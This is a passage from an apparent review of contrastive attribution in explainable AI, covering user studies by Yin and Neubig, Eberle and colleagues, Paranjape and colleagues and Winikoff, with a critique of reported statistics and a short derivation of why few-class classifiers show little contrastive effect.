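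*Why Someone Asked 'Why'* (Besch and Gerstenberg, 2026) tested which foil, or unstated alternative, people infer from a why-question. Four groups, 200 people in total, read the same 15 short scenes. The first group chose which of three alternatives someone had in mind when asking about a scene, such as why Sally opened a window in a hot room. The other groups judged what could happen next, which alternative was closest to what happened, or what could have happened instead. The inferred foils correlated most strongly with what could have happened instead (0.82), followed by closeness (0.62) and what people had expected beforehand (0.58).

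The second most likely token is the easiest foil to choose automatically, but a reader who has just seen a wrong answer may be thinking of the right one, even if the model ranked it tenth. Tan and colleagues chose the highest-ranked token that would lead to a correct answer, which is probably closer to what a reader has in mind. Asking another language model to guess the foil seems risky. Besch and Gerstenberg found that GPT-5.2's most frequent choice matched people's in only 10 of 15 scenes, and they suggest that chatbot users may have to state the foil themselves.

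### What "helpful" can mean

Contrastive attribution doesn't necessarily help people understand a model, even if people do explain by contrast. Researchers have tested at least three kinds of help. An attribution is plausible if it matches the words that people would mark as reasons, and simulatable if it helps people predict the model's output. People may also prefer the attribution, or trust the model more after seeing it.

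Jacovi and colleagues studied a classifier that assigns short biographies to 27 professions. About 90% of the paralegals in its data are women. They masked names and pronouns in biographies that the classifier had labelled "paralegal", then measured that label's share of its combined probability with a second label, the foil. The share fell by an average of 10.5 percentage points with "attorney" as the foil, but by only 0.02 points with "composer".

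The contrast therefore shows that the classifier uses names and pronouns to tell paralegals from attorneys. Few people would mark "she" as a reason for calling someone a paralegal, so an attribution that highlighted the word would match human markings less well. It would still help someone predict the classifier's mistakes.

### Guessing GPT-2's next word

Yin and Neubig asked ten graduate students in machine learning to predict GPT-2's preferences between words. The students saw the beginnings of sentences, each with two candidates for the next word. They had to say which candidate GPT-2 gave the higher probability, and whether the explanation had helped them decide.

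Ten of the 20 word pairs, such as "herself" and "himself", came from the grammatical sentences in BLiMP. The other ten, such as "wine" and "grape", were pairs that GPT-2 easily confuses. Each student worked through 40 sentences for each of ten pairs, all with the same randomly chosen kind of explanation. GPT-2 ranked the correct word higher in exactly half of the sentences, so students couldn't do well by always choosing the correct word.

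The study compared gradient-times-input and erasure explanations, each with and without a foil, and a condition with no explanation. Yin and Neubig left out gradient norm, partly because it has no sign.

| Explanation shown | Correct predictions | When GPT-2 chose the right word | When GPT-2 chose the wrong word | Explanation rated useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 74.5% | 48.3% | |
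| Gradient times input | 64.0% | 78.3% | 49.8% | 62.1% |
| Gradient times input, with foil | 65.6% | 79.0% | 52.3% | 63.9% |
| Erasure | 63.1% | 79.0% | 47.3% | 46.5% |
| Erasure, with foil | 64.6% | 77.0% | 52.3% | 64.9% |

Yin and Neubig report that the foil significantly improved accuracy for both methods, and that students found contrastive explanations useful significantly more often. The accuracy claim looks doubtful. The percentages imply 800 answers in each condition, so with the foil, students gave 13 more correct answers for gradient times input and 12 more for erasure. If the answers were independent, the standard error of each difference would be about 2.4 percentage points, larger than either difference.

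Yin and Neubig's statistical analysis rightly allows for differences between students and between word pairs, but it gives one overall effect on accuracy instead of one for each method. That effect is 1.5 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.050, right at the usual threshold. Some of the other effects are hard to reconcile with the table above. The analysis gives a gain of 2.6 points on sentences where GPT-2 was right and a loss of 1.0 point where it was wrong, but in the raw averages the foil lowered accuracy by 0.6 points where GPT-2 was right and raised it by 3.8 where it was wrong. Adjusting for students and word pairs may explain the difference, but Yin and Neubig don't state which conditions the effects compare.

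The usefulness ratings are clearer. Adding the foil to erasure raised the share of explanations that students called useful by 18 percentage points, far more than chance would produce. Adding it to gradient times input raised the share by less than 2 points, which could easily be chance. Students may also have been better at judging when to rely on contrastive erasure than on ordinary erasure. With contrastive erasure, they predicted correctly 70.5% of the time when they found the explanation useful and 53.7% when they didn't, compared with 65.9% and 60.8% for ordinary erasure. However, an explanation may seem useful just because it agrees with an easy guess.

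All of the small gain in accuracy came from sentences that GPT-2 got wrong. Across both methods, including the foil led to 30 more correct answers on those sentences and 5 fewer on the rest. This is encouraging because people most need explanations for mistakes, but 52% accuracy is still about chance.

The design also favours contrastive explanations, as in Yin and Neubig's grammatical tests, because the question names two words and only the contrastive explanation takes both into account. Students also saw an explanation of the output they had to predict, which could give the answer away. Yin and Neubig acknowledge this risk but consider it small for highlighted words. A stricter test would have people study some explanations and then predict the model's choices on new sentences without seeing explanations for them.

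Studies with people are slow, so some researchers now have a language model do the predicting. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), describing the highest-scoring words to such a predictor barely changed its accuracy or lowered it. Among attribution-based explanations, describing the highest-scoring sentence helped most. Single words may provide too little information, whatever the target. These results may not apply to people, though, because *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models can bypass the explanation when predicting.

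### Marking words in biographies

The main evidence against contrastive attribution comes from a comparison with human annotations. In *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023) used four English text datasets: two on sentiment, one of biographies from five medical occupations, and one of articles about animals from eight biological classes. They trained RoBERTa, GPT-2 and T5 models in three sizes each, then applied LRP, gradient times input and gradient norm to either the predicted label's logit or a logit difference.

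They measured agreement between markings with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. For sentiment, where they tested LRP on one RoBERTa model, the contrastive and ordinary attributions agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.99. For the other two collections, they correlated the two rankings for all nine models:

| Texts | Model size | RoBERTa | GPT-2 | T5 |
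|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | small | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.38 |
| Biographies | base | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Biographies | large | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Animals | small | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Animals | base | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Animals | large | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.54 |

The foil barely changed the rankings for RoBERTa, changed them somewhat for GPT-2, and changed them considerably for T5.

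Eberle and colleagues also had people mark words in 100 of the biographies. For each biography, three people marked the words that showed why it described, say, a surgeon, and three marked the words that showed why it described a surgeon rather than a foil, such as a physician. People marked about 4 words on average with a foil and 8 without one. In one surgeon's biography, people marked "medical degree" only when they had no foil, which makes sense because physicians have medical degrees too.

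Some of this reduction may come from the instructions, which told people given a foil to leave out any words that supported the other occupation. Eberle and colleagues also ran a trial round for the foil version and excluded people whose markings agreed poorly with others', so the two groups may have differed in how strictly they marked words.

Although people marked fewer words when given a foil, they mostly chose the same ones. Agreement between the two versions was about as high as agreement between people who answered the same version. Agreement was lowest for physicians' biographies, which have few telling words, and highest for dentists' biographies.

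The models' attributions matched the human markings about equally well with and without a foil. Across all the biographies, the difference in kappa was at most 0.06. Giving people a foil didn't make their markings resemble the contrastive attributions more closely either. Eberle and colleagues conclude that people don't necessarily explain by contrast.

For each biography, Eberle and colleagues took as many of the model's highest-scoring words as people had marked. If people had marked four words, the comparison used the model's top four, so a contrastive attribution that put nearly all of its score on two words would have gained nothing from being more selective.

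People also marked reasons for the correct occupation, without knowing what the model had relied on. All three kinds of model gave high scores to some gendered words, especially for nurses and surgeons. In this collection, 91% of the nurses are women and 85% of the surgeons are men. People didn't mark any gendered words, so an attribution that faithfully revealed the model's bias would score lower when compared with their markings.

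### Why a few classes leave little to subtract

With only two classes, one would expect the foil to make almost no difference. For a text whose correct label is $t$, the gradients of the usual training loss, $-\log p_t$, with respect to the two logits are

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p_t)}{\partial z_t} = p_t - 1, \qquad \frac{\partial(-\log p_t)}{\partial z_f} = p_f = 1 - p_t$$

These are equal and opposite. Training therefore changes the two rows of a newly added final layer by equal and opposite amounts, and their sum stays close to its small random starting value. As a result, $z_f \approx -z_t$, and so

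$$z_t - z_f \approx 2z_t$$

The contrastive scores are about twice the ordinary ones and rank the words in the same order. Eberle and colleagues give a similar explanation without the algebra. They say that LRP already accounts for the alternative when there is only one.

With more classes, the gradients still sum to zero, so the average of the rows also stays close to its starting value. A classifier's plain logit is then already close to the mean-subtracted logit, and with few classes, subtracting the mean removes much of an increase shared by several classes. Suppose a word puts three of the five occupations ahead of the other two by $d$ without changing the average logit. It raises each of the three logits by only $0.4d$ and lowers the other two by $0.6d$. In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a word that did the same for three tokens would raise each of their logits by almost $d$.

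The results for T5 support this explanation. Eberle and colleagues trained RoBERTa and GPT-2 with a separate final layer that had one output per class. T5 instead generates the label as text, so its attributions explain the logits of tokens from its whole vocabulary. For T5 the foil changed the rankings most on the biographies. T5's different architecture may also have contributed.

A classifier that can output only five occupations also doesn't need evidence that the answer should be an occupation. A language model completing "She works as a" does need that evidence, which supports "nurse", "surgeon" and hundreds of other tokens together, much as "capital" supports Paris, London and Rome.

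Eberle and colleagues found that contrastive and ordinary attributions resembled each other more when the model was more certain of its label, especially for RoBERTa. The image experiments on close calls had a similar result. Most of the models classified the animals with about 98% accuracy, so close calls were probably rare there.

The two studies are therefore compatible. Yin and Neubig tested whether attributions help people predict a language model, while Eberle and colleagues tested whether attributions for classifiers match the reasons people would give. Both could be right even about the same model, since the words that help someone predict its choice may be ones nobody would give as a reason. Eberle and colleagues expect contrasts to be most useful for models that generate text, and think that classifiers with hundreds of similar labels might give different results. Yin and Neubig's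 improvement in accuracy is also so small that there is little conflict to explain.

### Preference and trust

People often contrast alternatives when a task presents two side by side. In *Prompting Contrastive Explanations for Commonsense Reasoning Tasks*, Paranjape, Michael and colleagues (2021) had ten people answer 100 two-choice questions and explain their reasoning however they liked. The explanations explicitly compared the two answers for 76% of the questions from one collection and 64% from the other. People may have contrasted alternatives less naturally in Eberle and colleagues' ordinary version because they saw only one occupation.

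Paranjape and colleagues then had language models write explanations such as "peanuts are salty while raisins tend to be sweet". They compared these with an earlier method, in which a model asks itself clarifying questions and answers them. Crowd workers judged whether each explanation added helpful evidence for the correct answer:

| Questions | Clarifying questions, rated helpful | Contrastive explanations, rated helpful |
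|---|---|---|
| Winogrande (which of two things a sentence refers to) | 22.5% | 42.8% |
| PIQA (how to do practical tasks) | 27.7% | 32.8% |

Contrastive explanations were clearly more popular on Winogrande, but most still didn't count as helpful. These ratings concern written arguments for a correct answer, so they don't show whether people would prefer contrastive attribution scores or learn more about a model from them.

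No user study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared attribution to a single logit with attribution to a logit difference. Recent work uses contrastive attribution. Tan and colleagues, for example, used it to diagnose wrong answers, but they did not compare it with a single-logit version.

The closest recent experiment is in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026), which concerns programs that choose actions from explicit goals, beliefs and preferences. Winikoff started with the full explanation of an action and removed the reasons that didn't bear on the choice between it and a foil. In one example, a program on its way to make coffee fetches its own staff card instead of borrowing a colleague's. The full explanation of why it fetched its own card has six parts, but the answer to "why your own card rather than a colleague's?" has only two, that it had a card and that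 it preferred using its own.

Winikoff analysed answers from 104 people, who read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. They preferred the contrastive explanation in two of the six scenarios, the full explanation in two, and neither significantly in the other two. The perceived quality of the two explanations didn't differ significantly in any scenario.

People trusted the system more with contrastive explanations than with full ones, at 3.5 versus 3.0 out of 5 for the robot and 3.67 versus 3.17 for the drone. But neither kind produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two scenarios, people who read the full explanation were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who read none. Trust is also a doubtful measure of whether an explanation helps, because an explanation that raised trust equally for good and bad decisions would do harm.

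In one of the scenarios where people preferred the full explanation, the contrastive explanation used a badly chosen foil. The robot had flipped a pancake with a spatula, and the contrastive explanation covered why it hadn't tossed the pancake instead. That left out that the pancake was ready to flip, which is the obvious answer for anyone wondering why the robot flipped it at that moment. Winikoff suggests letting users name the foil themselves.
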